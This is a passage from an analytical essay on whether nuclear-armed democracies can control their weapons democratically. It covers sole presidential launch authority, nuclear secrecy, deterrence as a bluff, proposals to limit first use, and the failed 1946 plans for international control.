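Even retaliation may be less urgent than it looks. According to a 1954 estimate, ten ten-megaton hydrogen bombs could effectively destroy the United Kingdom, and about fifteen would destroy France. After such an attack, there would be almost nothing left for retaliation to protect. A country the size of the United States might survive the first round and limit further damage by quickly destroying the enemy's remaining missiles, if it could reach them. But if the aim is only to deter, retaliation can come later, because missile submarines should survive an attack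 and could fire weeks or even months afterwards.

The political leaders are easier to destroy than the submarines, and strategists call a strike that kills them decapitation. Van Buuren finds that this threat creates a paradox. A democracy wants an elected civilian, rather than whichever officer is still alive, to decide whether to retaliate. But that civilian may be dead in half an hour, so the decision has to be too quick to share. One person therefore makes it alone, which is undemocratic.

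The paradox arises because a government wants three things but can have only two: an elected decision-maker, time to consult, and certainty that retaliation will follow. If elected leaders take time to consult, they may die before they decide. If officers inherit the authority, someone will be there to use it and need not hurry, but nobody elected them. If an elected leader has to be sure of retaliating, there is no time to consult. Cold War governments mostly settled for an elected leader who would have to decide quickly, and kept delegation to officers in reserve. France also appears to have arranged for an unelected stand-in, the *inconnu de province* or "anonymous provincial", to take over in wartime. Keeping the name secret protects this person from attack, but it also prevents voters from holding him or her to account.

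### What a vote for deterrence means

Van Buuren thinks that deterrence, as governments usually practise it, also prevents citizens from controlling the weapons in advance by electing a leader whose nuclear policy they approve of. A government can openly plan to use nuclear weapons in war if most voters are willing to, or openly disarm if most want to get rid of them. But many people may want to threaten retaliation without ever carrying it out, and even debating that policy in public would reveal the bluff.

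A candidate who wants to deter but would never fire therefore has to sound like one who would. If voters suspect a bluff, their vote for either candidate is not consent to nuclear war, and if they take both at their word, those who want only deterrence have nobody to vote for. Either way, the winner has no mandate to launch. Voters who would approve of a launch only in some circumstances have the same problem, because a candidate who says exactly when they would launch weakens deterrence against any lesser provocation.

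Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wrote in 1983 that he had privately advised Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and that he believed they had accepted the advice. Throughout those years, NATO's public strategy included a threat to use them first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. If McNamara was right, Americans who voted for Johnson in 1964 did not know their president's real position on using nuclear weapons first.

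Voters could still compare Johnson's temperament with that of his opponent, Barry Goldwater, even if they couldn't compare the two men's secret intentions. Goldwater had talked loosely about nuclear weapons, and Johnson's campaign made an issue of it. Van Buuren's argument shows that an election cannot supply informed consent to a launch, but it leaves open the possibility that elections help voters judge which candidate is likelier to order one.

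Taken to an extreme, the need for credibility would justify silencing dissent, since an enemy who sees that the public would never accept a launch may stop believing the threat. Van Buuren finds that nuclear democracies did not formally restrict speech for this purpose, but instead insulated the launch decision from public opinion. If one person can order a launch without public support, the threat stays credible despite protests. This reason for sole authority is independent of missile flight times.

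### Secrets from the enemy and secrets from voters

If citizens can neither take part in a launch nor approve one in advance, they might still judge their government's nuclear record afterwards, but they need to know what it is to do so. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons". According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, as reported in Physics World, officials could read this wording to mean that nuclear weapons information was "born secret" no matter who produced it or where, even if a private citizen had worked it out.

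In 1979 the American government applied this idea in court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* recounts that the article's author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and no access to restricted data. The government eventually dropped the case. Van Buuren adds that such a rule made it impossible to know what counted as secret, and that the habits it encouraged spread well beyond nuclear weapons.

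The British government hid even its decision to build a bomb. In January 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, approved the project in a small committee of ministers. He left out Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, who had objected to the cost, and did not take the matter to the full cabinet. Parliament learned about it in May 1948, when the defence minister gave a brief answer to a question the government had arranged. The spending stayed hidden among other items in the budget, so voters at the next election could know that Britain was building a bomb but not how much it cost.

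Chevaline, a programme to help Britain's Polaris missiles get past the defences around Moscow, stayed hidden for longer. Conservative ministers began it in the early 1970s. Labour ministers continued it after 1974, although their party's October 1974 manifesto renounced any move towards a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. The government told Parliament about Chevaline in January 1980, after three general elections, when the cost had reached about £1 billion. Labour's leaders could have argued that improving an old missile was different from building a new one, but voters could not judge that argument because they did not know about the programme.

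Governments have good reasons for some nuclear secrecy. They want to stop bomb designs from spreading, protect their weapons from attack and keep their threats believable. The secrecy of Attlee's decision is hard to justify on these grounds, since knowing that Britain wanted a bomb would not have helped anyone else to build one. Van Buuren argues that nobody can say how much secrecy these aims require, so officials can use them to hide whatever is embarrassing. Even in the United States, which she considers the most transparent nuclear state, officials denied accidents, distorted the record of them and greatly understated what the arsenal cost. Voters in France and Sweden also knew little about their countries' nuclear programmes.

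Voters can make little use of information that comes out very late. Van Buuren cites a finding that American nuclear documents take 57 years on average to reach the public. At that rate, a paper written during the Cuban missile crisis would have appeared in 2019, when the youngest eligible voters of 1962 were mostly in their late seventies. Scarry counts nine occasions on which presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons, and says the public knew about only one at the time. She told Harvard Magazine that presidents might have to report every year how often they had considered a nuclear option.

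That proposal would suit a government that means its threats better than one that bluffs. Secrecy can be democratic if citizens decide what kinds of things officials may hide and can check for abuse later, but a bluff does not allow even that. Van Buuren points out that a government that admits to lying about its intentions reveals about as much as one that admits it will not fire.

### Accountability after a nuclear war

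Citizens who had no say in the decision to fight a conventional war can still resist it. They can dodge the draft, refuse to enlist or disrupt production, and soldiers who no longer believe in the cause fight badly. Van Buuren treats this as a crude form of democratic participation. It works because conventional war needs many people for a long time, whereas a few crews can carry out a nuclear exchange in minutes, leaving citizens no time to withdraw their consent once it has begun.

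After a nuclear war, survivors may have no working state in which to hold anyone responsible. The leaders and most of the voters may be dead, and courts and elections may no longer function. Survivors would also struggle to find out what had happened. Each side might believe that the other had fired first, or a government might have "retaliated" against a false alarm. Voters are likely to judge a leader who started the war differently from one who responded to an attack, but the war might have destroyed the evidence they would need to tell which had happened.

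This argument is strongest when both sides have nuclear weapons. Truman, the only leader who has used them in war, attacked a country that had none. American democracy remained intact, and voters elected him in 1948, three years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Van Buuren accepts that accountability may survive some uses of nuclear weapons, but she argues that a government that attacks another nuclear power cannot know that its own institutions will survive.

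### People outside the nuclear states

Van Buuren's last argument concerns people whom a state attacks with nuclear weapons but who cannot vote there. The people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, had no vote in the 1948 US presidential election. The argument would apply even if a nuclear-armed state could hold a referendum before every launch.

Political theorists commonly use two principles to decide who should have a vote. The "all affected" principle includes everyone whom a decision affects. The narrower "all subjected" principle includes only those whom a state coerces, by force or the threat of it. A nuclear war could cause famine on every continent, so everyone is affected. Deterrence threatens whole populations with punishment for what their governments do, which van Buuren counts as coercion. By either test, the voters of a few nuclear-armed states make decisions that belong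 to all of humanity. In a shorter essay, *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, van Buuren calculates that if every American and Russian could vote on whether to have a nuclear war, about 6 per cent of humanity would have a say in ending civilisation.

The problem was more immediate for allies under American protection. Their voters may have chosen the alliance democratically, but they could not vote out the American president. In the 1980s the Netherlands had the largest protests in its history against nuclear weapons, but van Buuren notes that the weapons already on Dutch soil were secretly replaced anyway.

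The argument from outsiders may apply too broadly. Carbon emissions, interest rates and conventional wars also affect foreigners who cannot vote on them. If excluding those people makes a policy undemocratic, then much of what every national democracy does is undemocratic, and nuclear weapons are only the worst case. Van Buuren herself says that such limits are not unique to nuclear weapons. A reader who thinks democracy means self-government by the citizens of one state can reject this part of her article and accept the rest, but still has to explain why Dutch or Japanese lives should depend on an American election.

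### Inherent limits and chosen ones

Van Buuren concludes that nuclear-armed states can never be fully democratic but could be much more democratic than they have been. She sorts the losses to democracy as follows.

| Loss of democratic control | Where it comes from | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides on first use | Chosen | Bringing in legislators or judges |
| One person decides on retaliation | Chosen: the strategy demands a fast and certain response | Delayed retaliation or existential deterrence |
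| Voters cannot learn what candidates would do | Chosen: the strategy demands a credible intention to launch | Existential deterrence |
| Governments hide costs, accidents and past decisions | Mostly chosen | Keeping secret only technical details of designs and vulnerabilities |
| Citizens cannot stop a nuclear war or hold anyone answerable for it | Inherent: speed and destructiveness | Disarmament |
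| Outsiders have no say | Inherent: global reach | Disarmament, or a world government |

"Existential deterrence" is the idea that an arsenal deters simply by existing, because an attacker who cannot rule out nuclear retaliation will hold back, whatever anyone has promised. The deterrence inequality, *p* × *D* > *G*, shows why this might work. If the damage from retaliation, *D*, is a thousand times the attacker's expected gain, *G*, then any probability of retaliation, *p*, above one in a thousand is enough to deter. If a country let its legislature debate before retaliating, and this cut the probability from 95 per cent to 50, the probability would still be 500 times the threshold. The country would not need to bluff, and its voters could say openly that they hoped never to fire.

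However, nobody can look up the real values of *G* and *D*, and what matters is how an adversary sees them, possibly in the middle of a crisis. A government that sets *p* too low may lose its country, while one that sets it needlessly high loses only some democracy and may not notice. This asymmetry helps explain why governments with very different constitutions all concentrated the decision. Under existential deterrence, citizens would also have to think that the weapons frighten the enemy while trusting that their own side will never use them. Van Buuren compares this to doublethink, though she does not consider it impossible.

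Delayed retaliation requires less of the public. The state promises to respond days or weeks after an attack, once it has re-formed some kind of government. India has chosen this policy. Part of the change would be quite simple for the United States. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bomb Control*, a review of Scarry's book, points out that the president has only minutes to decide because land-based missiles might be destroyed before they can be launched. If those missiles came off high alert, the president would have hours or days to consult, and the submarines could still retaliate. American missile submarines began their patrols in 1960, so this option existed for most of the Cold War. Delayed retaliation carries a risk, because a country that has just suffered a nuclear attack may not manage to form a new government, and its enemy might invade in the meantime. Washington preferred more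 certain retaliation, which may have been prudent, but it could have chosen otherwise.

### The comparison with emergency powers

Issues in Science and Technology argues against Scarry that democracies give their leaders special powers for other emergencies, and that few people think a state stops being democratic because its constitution provides for martial law. The Roman Republic allowed for a dictator in emergencies, and Congress has itself delegated to the president the authority to react promptly. Scarry had resisted this line of thought in an earlier law article, writing that we keep encountering in everyday life the claim that consent must give way when survival requires speed, but that social contract theory does not support it.

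Van Buuren's first reply, which she takes from Falk, is that emergency powers are supposed to end with the emergency, but nuclear war can break out at any time, so the president's power to launch never lapses. The Roman example supports this, since a dictator normally had to give up his office within six months. But permanence by itself is weak evidence that a power is monarchical, since police forces and central banks also have standing powers.

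Her better reply is that democracies can recover from the abuse of other emergency powers. Voters can throw out a government that misused martial law. Even a country that loses a war and is occupied can become a democracy again, as France and the Netherlands did after the Germans left. A large nuclear war could kill so many people and destroy so much that democracy never returned. Delegating a power is democratic only if the people who delegate it can later review how it was used, and a nuclear war might leave them unable to do so.

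A defender of the Cold War arrangement can still answer that Americans may have consented to giving one person the power to launch nuclear weapons. Although a launch is irreversible, Congress could have changed the law granting that power in any year from 1946 to 1991, and it did not. To resist this, van Buuren has to return to secrecy and bluff, and say that people who did not know about the accidents, the costs or their president's real intentions could not have consented. Her case that democracies lost control during the Cold War therefore depends largely on limits that governments chose, even though the limits she calls inherent sound more serious. The case is weaker to the extent that legislators and voters knew more, and could do more, than she allows.

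## The case that elected leaders and experts controlled the weapons well enough

During the Cold War, Americans voted for the president, the only person who could lawfully order a nuclear launch. Defenders of this arrangement regard it as democratic control in the ordinary sense, because voters in every democracy leave most decisions to people they can later remove. Walter Slocombe worked on arms control at the Pentagon in the late 1970s and ran its policy office from 1994 to 2001. In *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* (2006), he argues that a government can exclude parliament and the public from a military decision and still act democratically, as long as voters chose that government and it eventually answers to parliament.

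In Slocombe's view, the American system of civilian control was democratic because the civilians in charge had either won an election or answered to someone who had. He does not count every kind of civilian control as democratic. Dictators can also control their generals, and the Soviet Union gave custody of its first nuclear weapons to its security service rather than to the army.

### What Congress and civilian officials controlled

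Congress had its greatest influence over nuclear weapons through its control of spending. Slocombe recalls intense debates over most of the major programmes, from the missile build-up of the early 1960s to the MX, a large land-based missile of the 1980s. Senior officials and legislators examined these programmes in far more detail than conventional ones that cost as much. In 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping a system to defend missile silos, and in 1985 Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles, half as many as Reagan wanted. Born reports that after the Cold War Congress refused three years in a row to fund a new warhead that the Pentagon wanted for destroying deep bunkers.

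Civilians also took part in planning for war. The president issued a directive with broad guidance, the defense secretary turned it into more detailed instructions, and a military staff drew up the targets and attack options. The secretary had to approve the plan before it took effect, and he did so every year. Slocombe says civilians usually pressed for smaller options, while officers preferred plans they could be sure would work. Civilians gained more access to the plans as the Cold War went on. Still, only a handful of officers and even fewer civilians knew all the details. The armed services committees in Congress received briefings on the president's directive but not a copy.

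Slocombe's ranking of nuclear decisions weakens his case. He ranks whether to use the weapons as the most important, followed by whether to acquire them. The president alone could decide to use them, and Slocombe admits that no country has acquired them after a meaningful public debate. Legislators therefore had the most say over decisions he ranks lower, such as how many missiles to buy.

He also says that democratic control requires public debate, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that an elected executive can exclude such debate and remain democratic. The two claims are consistent if the public debates general policy and leaves particular decisions to the executive. That division is reasonable and roughly describes how Americans dealt with the MX, but it doesn't describe Chevaline, which British ministers hid from Parliament through three elections.

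When the American public did influence nuclear policy, it often wanted more weapons. Slocombe thinks alarm over supposed "gaps" with the Soviet Union pushed successive governments to build more than they would otherwise have thought necessary. This supports his case if democracy is defined procedurally.

### How the president came to hold the launch decision

Presidential control began as a way to restrain the armed forces. Although Harry Truman was president when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the historian Alex Wellerstein thinks Truman was possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the twentieth century, according to the summary of Wellerstein's latest book in *Books by Alex Wellerstein*.

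Truman had little to do with the order for those bombings, although Slocombe traces close presidential involvement back to them. According to President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project, wrote the order and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it on 25 July 1945. Truman gave no written approval, and Groves later described Truman's decision as "one of noninterference". On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb could be ready to drop in about a week. The army's chief of staff replied that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that day that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

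That order applied only to Japan. In May 1948 the secretary of the army, Kenneth Royall, was still asking who could authorise the use of the bomb, and he thought the military chiefs might do so on their own. The National Security Council answered in September, in a paper numbered NSC-30, that the decision belonged to the president. Truman meanwhile turned down most of the armed forces' requests to hold the weapons themselves, letting them have at most nine complete bombs, which began moving to Guam in 1951. Wellerstein thinks even this transfer was part of an unspoken political bargain, according to a review of his book by S-USIH, a society of intellectual historians. Truman wanted to dismiss Douglas MacArthur, the popular general who commanded in Korea, and transferring the bombs signalled that he still supported the military.

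This history helps the defence, because the alternative to presidential control in 1948 might well have been control by unelected generals. But it also suggests the rule was one president's answer to the problems of his time. Kennedy seems to have thought so. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) quotes him telling Denmark's foreign minister in December 1962 that there was no logical reason for the decision to rest with the president, and that "History had given him this power."

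Congress never voted to give the president the power to authorise the use of the bomb. In November 1950 the White House claimed that "by law" only the president could do so, but no statute regulated who could. The power rested on directives like NSC-30, and *President and the Bomb* notes that the argument from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief came later. Congress did not limit the power, which is some evidence that it consented, but weaker evidence than a vote would be.

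### Never without an order, always with one

Truman could control the bombs by keeping them in civilian hands. By January 1961, when Eisenhower left office, the armed forces had custody of about 90 per cent of more than 18,000 weapons, so presidents needed other means of control. Specialists call this the "never/always" problem, because the weapons must never go off without a legitimate order and always go off when there is one. Slocombe argues that civilian control requires both, since a president whose orders do not reach the forces is not in control.

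Electronic locks called permissive action links guarded against unauthorised use of the weapons. So did rules requiring more than one person to authenticate an order, and checks on the loyalty and mental stability of anyone with access to the weapons. These rules and checks mattered a great deal because the missiles on American submarines did not have the locks during the Cold War.

Predelegation, the president's advance permission for certain commanders to launch, dealt with the danger that a legitimate order might never come. Slocombe thinks such delegation is compatible with democracy if elected leaders set the conditions. He adds that democracies can settle in advance who takes over if the president dies, and people will accept the successor as legitimate, whereas a dictator's death may leave several people claiming his powers. This is a good argument for legal rules of succession but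 a weaker one for predelegation as Eisenhower practised it, since voters did not know what he had authorised.

### Deterrence and the garrison state

In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell warned that modern war might produce "garrison states", in which specialists in violence would run societies permanently organised for fighting. Aaron Friedberg argues in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) that the United States avoided becoming one in large part because Americans distrusted strong government. That distrust limited taxes, conscription and industrial planning, and pushed Washington towards a strategy that relied on advanced weapons rather than mass armies. Friedberg and the German journalist Josef Joffe support the idea that deterrence protected democracies at home by sparing them constant mobilisation. If so, Deudney's observation that nuclear weapons need few people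 counts in the weapons' favour.

Nuclear weapons made it possible for a country to do without mass mobilisation, but the country also had to want to. Britain announced in 1957 that it would end conscription and rely more heavily on nuclear deterrence, and it called up its last conscripts in 1960. The Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal but still kept an enormous conscript army. The United States benefited less than Britain. It kept the draft until 1973 and sent conscripts to fight in Korea and Vietnam, where its nuclear weapons did not bring victory. Friedberg's explanation suggests that Americans wanted to avoid mass mobilisation for reasons that had little to do with the bomb.

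The weapons also did some damage to freedom at home. Doyle cites the political scientist Reg Whitaker on the anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s. Soviet spies had stolen nuclear secrets, but Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies turned the hunt for them into a persecution of suspected communists and homosexuals that widely violated privacy and due process. This fell far short of a garrison state, and American politics recovered from it. Still, an assessment that credits the bomb with sparing citizens from conscription should also include the harm they suffered because of fear for its secrets.

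### Dahl's answer to the guardians

A defender might argue that citizens did not need much control because the people in charge knew what they were doing. Robert Dahl took this idea seriously in his 1985 book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*. "Guardianship" means rule by a qualified few on behalf of citizens judged unfit to decide, as in Plato's classic example of philosopher-kings. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture in Chile drawn from the book, Dahl grants that probably no other field of policy offers a better case for guardianship, since few are as complicated as nuclear weapons and none could do so much harm to so many people.

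True guardians would need to understand what is morally right, know how to achieve it, and have the "virtue" to pursue the public good rather than their own. Dahl begins with morality. Drawing on a 1983 letter from America's Catholic bishops, he asks whether a nuclear war could ever be justified and whether a government may threaten one to prevent it. He also asks when a government may use the weapons and against which targets, and when it would be better to surrender than to fight on. Training in physics or military affairs does not equip people to answer these questions. Dahl suspects that working on nuclear strategy may even dull people's moral sense, because strategists can get through the day more easily if they don't think about such questions.

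Dahl gives examples of experts failing despite their greater technical knowledge. American planners decided to put several warheads on each missile, each with its own target. Critics used common sense to predict that the Soviets would do the same. The Soviets did, and arms control became harder. By 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to missiles with one warhead. In 1982 the North American air defence command still had no reliable emergency power supply for its warning centre. Dahl also quotes the official responsible for the president's nuclear briefcase from Johnson's time to Carter's, who said that to his knowledge no president ever received an update on its contents, which changed constantly.

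Even with perfect technical knowledge, someone would still have to decide which risk to take. Dahl imagines two strategies. The first has a substantial chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but a war would kill virtually every American. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. If the chance of war is *a* under the first strategy and *b* under the second, the second has fewer expected deaths as long as *b* is less than 4*a*. An expert might be able to estimate *a* and *b*. But someone who thinks that losing the whole nation is more than four times as bad as losing a quarter of it will set a higher threshold, and no expertise can show which threshold is right.

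Slocombe could accept nearly all of this, because his experts worked for an elected president. Dahl agrees that the American officials who made nuclear policy were under political control formally and, to some extent, in practice. But he questions whether citizens had delegated their authority to these officials or lost it. People can delegate a decision safely only if they understand enough to set the terms. If they do not understand enough, Dahl writes in a passage that Foreign Policy In Focus quotes from the book, "the external forms of democracy clothe a de facto regime of guardianship".

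Dahl shows what experts lack more convincingly than he shows that citizens would do better. He argues that people who govern themselves can learn from their mistakes and mature morally, but Runciman's problem applies, since a nuclear war may leave nobody to learn from it. Dahl also recommends choosing the form of government whose failures are least terrible. He says an imperfect democracy is a misfortune, while an imperfect dictatorship is an abomination. This argument is strong for government in general but weaker for nuclear weapons, because a democracy that blundered into a nuclear war could kill as many people as a dictatorship could.

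Dahl's remedy was to help citizens learn enough to delegate properly. His 1985 book suggests ways to draw them into nuclear decisions, and information technology has since made many of these more or less real. Foreign Policy In Focus, which supports abolishing the weapons, dismisses these ideas as "so much tweaking". In *Democracy and its critics* (1989), Dahl proposed a "minipopulus", a random sample of about a thousand citizens who would study one issue for perhaps a year, with help from specialists, and then announce what they thought the government should do. Such a group could not help decide on a launch, but it could consider whether the country should threaten to use nuclear weapons first, which depends more on values than on secret information. In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (1987), he called his proposed institutions "well within human reach", but admitted that he could not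 identify the historical forces likely to bring them about.

### Sharing the decision to strike first

Some people who accept that a president may need to retaliate within minutes still want someone else to agree before the United States uses nuclear weapons first. In 2017 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would have required the permission of Congress for a first strike. In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith went further and proposed a policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

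Neither bill became law. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so supporters have had to reintroduce versions since. Official policy has not changed. In November 2024 the Defense Department told Congress that the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment", and in September 2025 Knight-Boyle still described the president as the only person in the country who could order a launch.

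The constitutional argument for these bills is that using nuclear weapons first means starting a war, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare one. Kennette Benedict, a former publisher of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, adds that the founders divided the war power to keep a president from becoming a king. The practical argument is that presidents are fallible. Knight-Boyle mentions Kennedy's strong pain medication and Nixon's heavy drinking. After a gunman shot Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes along with the card carrying his nuclear codes, which the FBI found in a bin.

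Many voters seem to agree. In a 2023 poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 per cent of Americans said they were uncomfortable with sole authority. Majorities want Congress and military leaders to have a greater role in authorising nuclear use, according to a study on The Republic of Agora (2025). These findings are awkward for the defence, which relies on voters' consent, because voters may choose the president willingly and still dislike how much power comes with the office.

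Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, opposed a legal ban on first use. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), he wrote that in the worst cases there would be too little time for a democratic process, and that the leader's wisdom and temperament would matter most. He wanted to support that leader with treaties and reliable communication between governments. His point about time is weak for most first strikes, since Washington would have had two or three days in a European war, according to the 1985 estimate. The supports he proposed have also become harder to rely on. He thought they were already eroding in 2016, and New START has since expired.

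A more serious objection is that Moscow might have taken NATO's threat of first use less seriously if Congress had needed to vote on it, and America's West German allies would have borne the consequences. The strength of this objection depends on whether a smaller chance of nuclear retaliation would still have deterred an invasion.

The bills would also have done little about false alarms. A president who wrongly believed Soviet missiles were on their way would have thought he was retaliating, so he would not have asked Congress for permission. Delaying retaliation or taking missiles off high alert would help more with that danger.

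A second official could respond faster than Congress. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that before a first strike the defense secretary should certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general that it was legal. President and the Bomb notes that many people wrongly believe the defense secretary already has to agree. Requiring more people to approve makes a reckless launch less likely and a failure to launch more likely. That is a good trade for first use, where hesitation does less harm than it might during an attack. But the president appoints both officials and could dismiss them, and they are less accountable to voters than he is. In the last days of Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders. That may have made the country safer, but no law allowed him,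 as an appointed official, to limit an elected one.

### Rawls and the emergency that does not end

Even if elected leaders controlled the weapons well, they still needed a moral justification for threatening to destroy cities. Doyle reconstructs one from Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which discusses deterrence only briefly. Rawls thought that liberal democracies have no reason to fight each other, so they could ban nuclear weapons among themselves if there were no outlaw states. Doyle expects Rawls's reply on the president's war powers to depend on the idea of a "supreme emergency", a threat so grave that a government may set aside rules it must normally follow.

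But Rawls applied that idea strictly. He condemned the bombing of Hiroshima, and also the Allies' bombing of cities after 1942, because he thought the supreme emergency had effectively passed by then. If it could pass in the middle of a world war, it is hard to see how one could have lasted the whole Cold War, including the years when the superpowers were signing treaties. A defender could reply that the weapons kept the emergency from arriving. That might justify owning them, but not destroying Soviet cities after deterrence had failed.

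Rawls also wanted leaders to resist public demands for revenge. Doyle thinks Rawls failed to foresee how strong those demands would be after a nuclear attack. This is also a problem for Slocombe's defence, because he treats accountability to voters as a reason to trust the president with the weapons. A president who refused on moral grounds to retaliate might be defying most of the people who elected him.

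Doyle sees another conflict in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which from 1970 required the United States and Britain to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. A democracy that believes in the rule of law ought to keep such a promise, but Doyle thinks it would also be wrong to leave its citizens exposed to a nuclear-armed enemy, so he sees no option free of moral wrong. Disarming unilaterally would not resolve the conflict, because the democracy's safety would then depend on whether its enemies disarmed too.

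## The case for stronger collective decision-making above the state

A democracy cannot make itself safe by disarming unilaterally, so some writers conclude that separate states should not make decisions about nuclear weapons at all. Giving Congress or the British cabinet more say would not satisfy them, because a government that served its own voters perfectly might still keep weapons that endanger everyone else.

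Simple accounting shows why. Suppose that an arsenal is worth *b* to the country that owns it and adds expected harm *h* to the world as a whole, and that a share *s* of this harm falls on the country's own living citizens. A government that looks after those citizens will keep the arsenal as long as

*b* > *s* × *h*.

Humanity would be better off without the arsenal whenever the harm it does the world, *h*, is larger than the good it does Americans, *b*. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if the harm fell evenly on everyone, an American arsenal could do the world almost 25 times as much harm as it did Americans good, and Americans would still gain by keeping it. Their share of the harm would actually be higher because Soviet missiles were aimed at them, but including harm to people not yet born in *h* would reduce it.

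*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, applies this reasoning across generations. According to its author's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, today's citizens and leaders get most of the benefits of nuclear weapons, while most of the expected harm falls on other countries, other species and later generations. Each generation may sensibly take the same gamble until one loses.

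A defender of deterrence can reply that if nuclear weapons prevented a third world war, they spared outsiders such as Swedes and Indians as well as Americans. That would reduce *h*, perhaps below zero, but nobody asked the Swedes or Indians whether they accepted the risk in exchange for the protection. Even a government that cared equally about everyone on Earth might refuse to disarm alone, because its rivals would still have their weapons and it could no longer deter them. Advocates of stronger collective decision-making therefore want a decision that binds every state at once.

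### The plans of 1946

Governments came closest to such a decision when only one country had the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had been urging international control since 1944, and Henry Stimson took up the idea in 1945. Late that year Truman agreed to commission a plan. Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, chaired the committee responsible for it, and David Lilienthal, head of a large public power company, led the consultants who wrote it. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas.

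The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 warned that inspectors would have to guess at countries' intentions, because the same materials and plants can serve power stations or bombs. A country could obey every rule until the day it decided to build a weapon. The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. National governments could do only harmless work, such as research with small quantities of material, and would need a licence for it. Any national enrichment plant would then break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

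The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized those on its soil would gain no monopoly, and other countries would have time to respond before it could build bombs. The report relied on this warning time and set out no punishments. The United States would hand over its materials, plants and knowledge to the authority in stages.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates they had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). He kept the international authority but added sanctions, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. According to Craig, the United States would give up no material or information until inspection was fully in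 place.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons outright.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns and runs them | An international authority owns or manages them | National governments keep them |
| Inspection | International, made easier by ownership | International, and complete before the United States gives anything up | None at first; Moscow accepted a limited form in 1947 |
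| Punishment | None specified; other states get early warning | Security Council action without a veto | Each government punishes violators under its own law; the veto stays |
| American bombs | The United States gives up its monopoly in stages | The United States disposes of them once controls work | Every owner destroys its bombs within three months |

Each government asked the other to take the first risk. Under Gromyko's treaty the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check on the Soviet Union, and under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspection while the United States still had its bombs. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, and in August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, whose secrecy rules applied even to allies. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's approach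 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### Why the plans failed

One explanation is that Baruch's changes to the original report led Moscow to reject the plan. American officials knew that the Soviet Union had started an atomic project, and Stalin knew that they knew. According to Craig, signing would therefore have exposed Stalin to immediate Security Council action that he could not veto. Craig also thinks Truman wanted a plan that Moscow would be blamed for rejecting. Some supporters of the original report objected to Baruch's changes.

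This is a good reason to doubt that Baruch's plan was a serious offer, but it does not show that the original would have succeeded. Craig thinks Stalin would never have accepted the original either, because he would have had to admit inspectors to the whole country and trust an agency staffed largely by Westerners while the United States kept its bombs. Washington had also lost interest in the original plan. In February 1946 a radio reporter revealed that Soviet spies had stolen atomic secrets, and Truman's advisers feared that the United States would hand over its bombs only to find that Moscow had secretly built its own.

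Craig argues that both plans failed because neither side could accept any arrangement that left room for cheating. A few hidden bombs could decide a war, so the American military chiefs thought even a "99% guarantee" was not good enough. Only an authority with overwhelming force could give a better guarantee, and in 1946 only the United States could have supplied that force. By accepting such an authority, Stalin would have been submitting to American supremacy under an international name. Craig's explanation does not depend on either government having been unusually foolish or dishonest. Nobody can test it fully, though, because Washington never formally offered Moscow the original plan.

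The Effective Altruism Forum summary puts more weight on what leaders believed. In 1946 people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. Their doubts were understandable, since the United States had about ten bombs, too few to end civilisation. The summary calls this an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to stop before anyone knows how dangerous it is, and by the time people agree on the danger, they have come to depend on it. But belief alone was not enough, since by the 1960s leaders on both sides understood that a nuclear war could destroy their countries and still did not revive international control.

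### Why states treat shared threats as national ones

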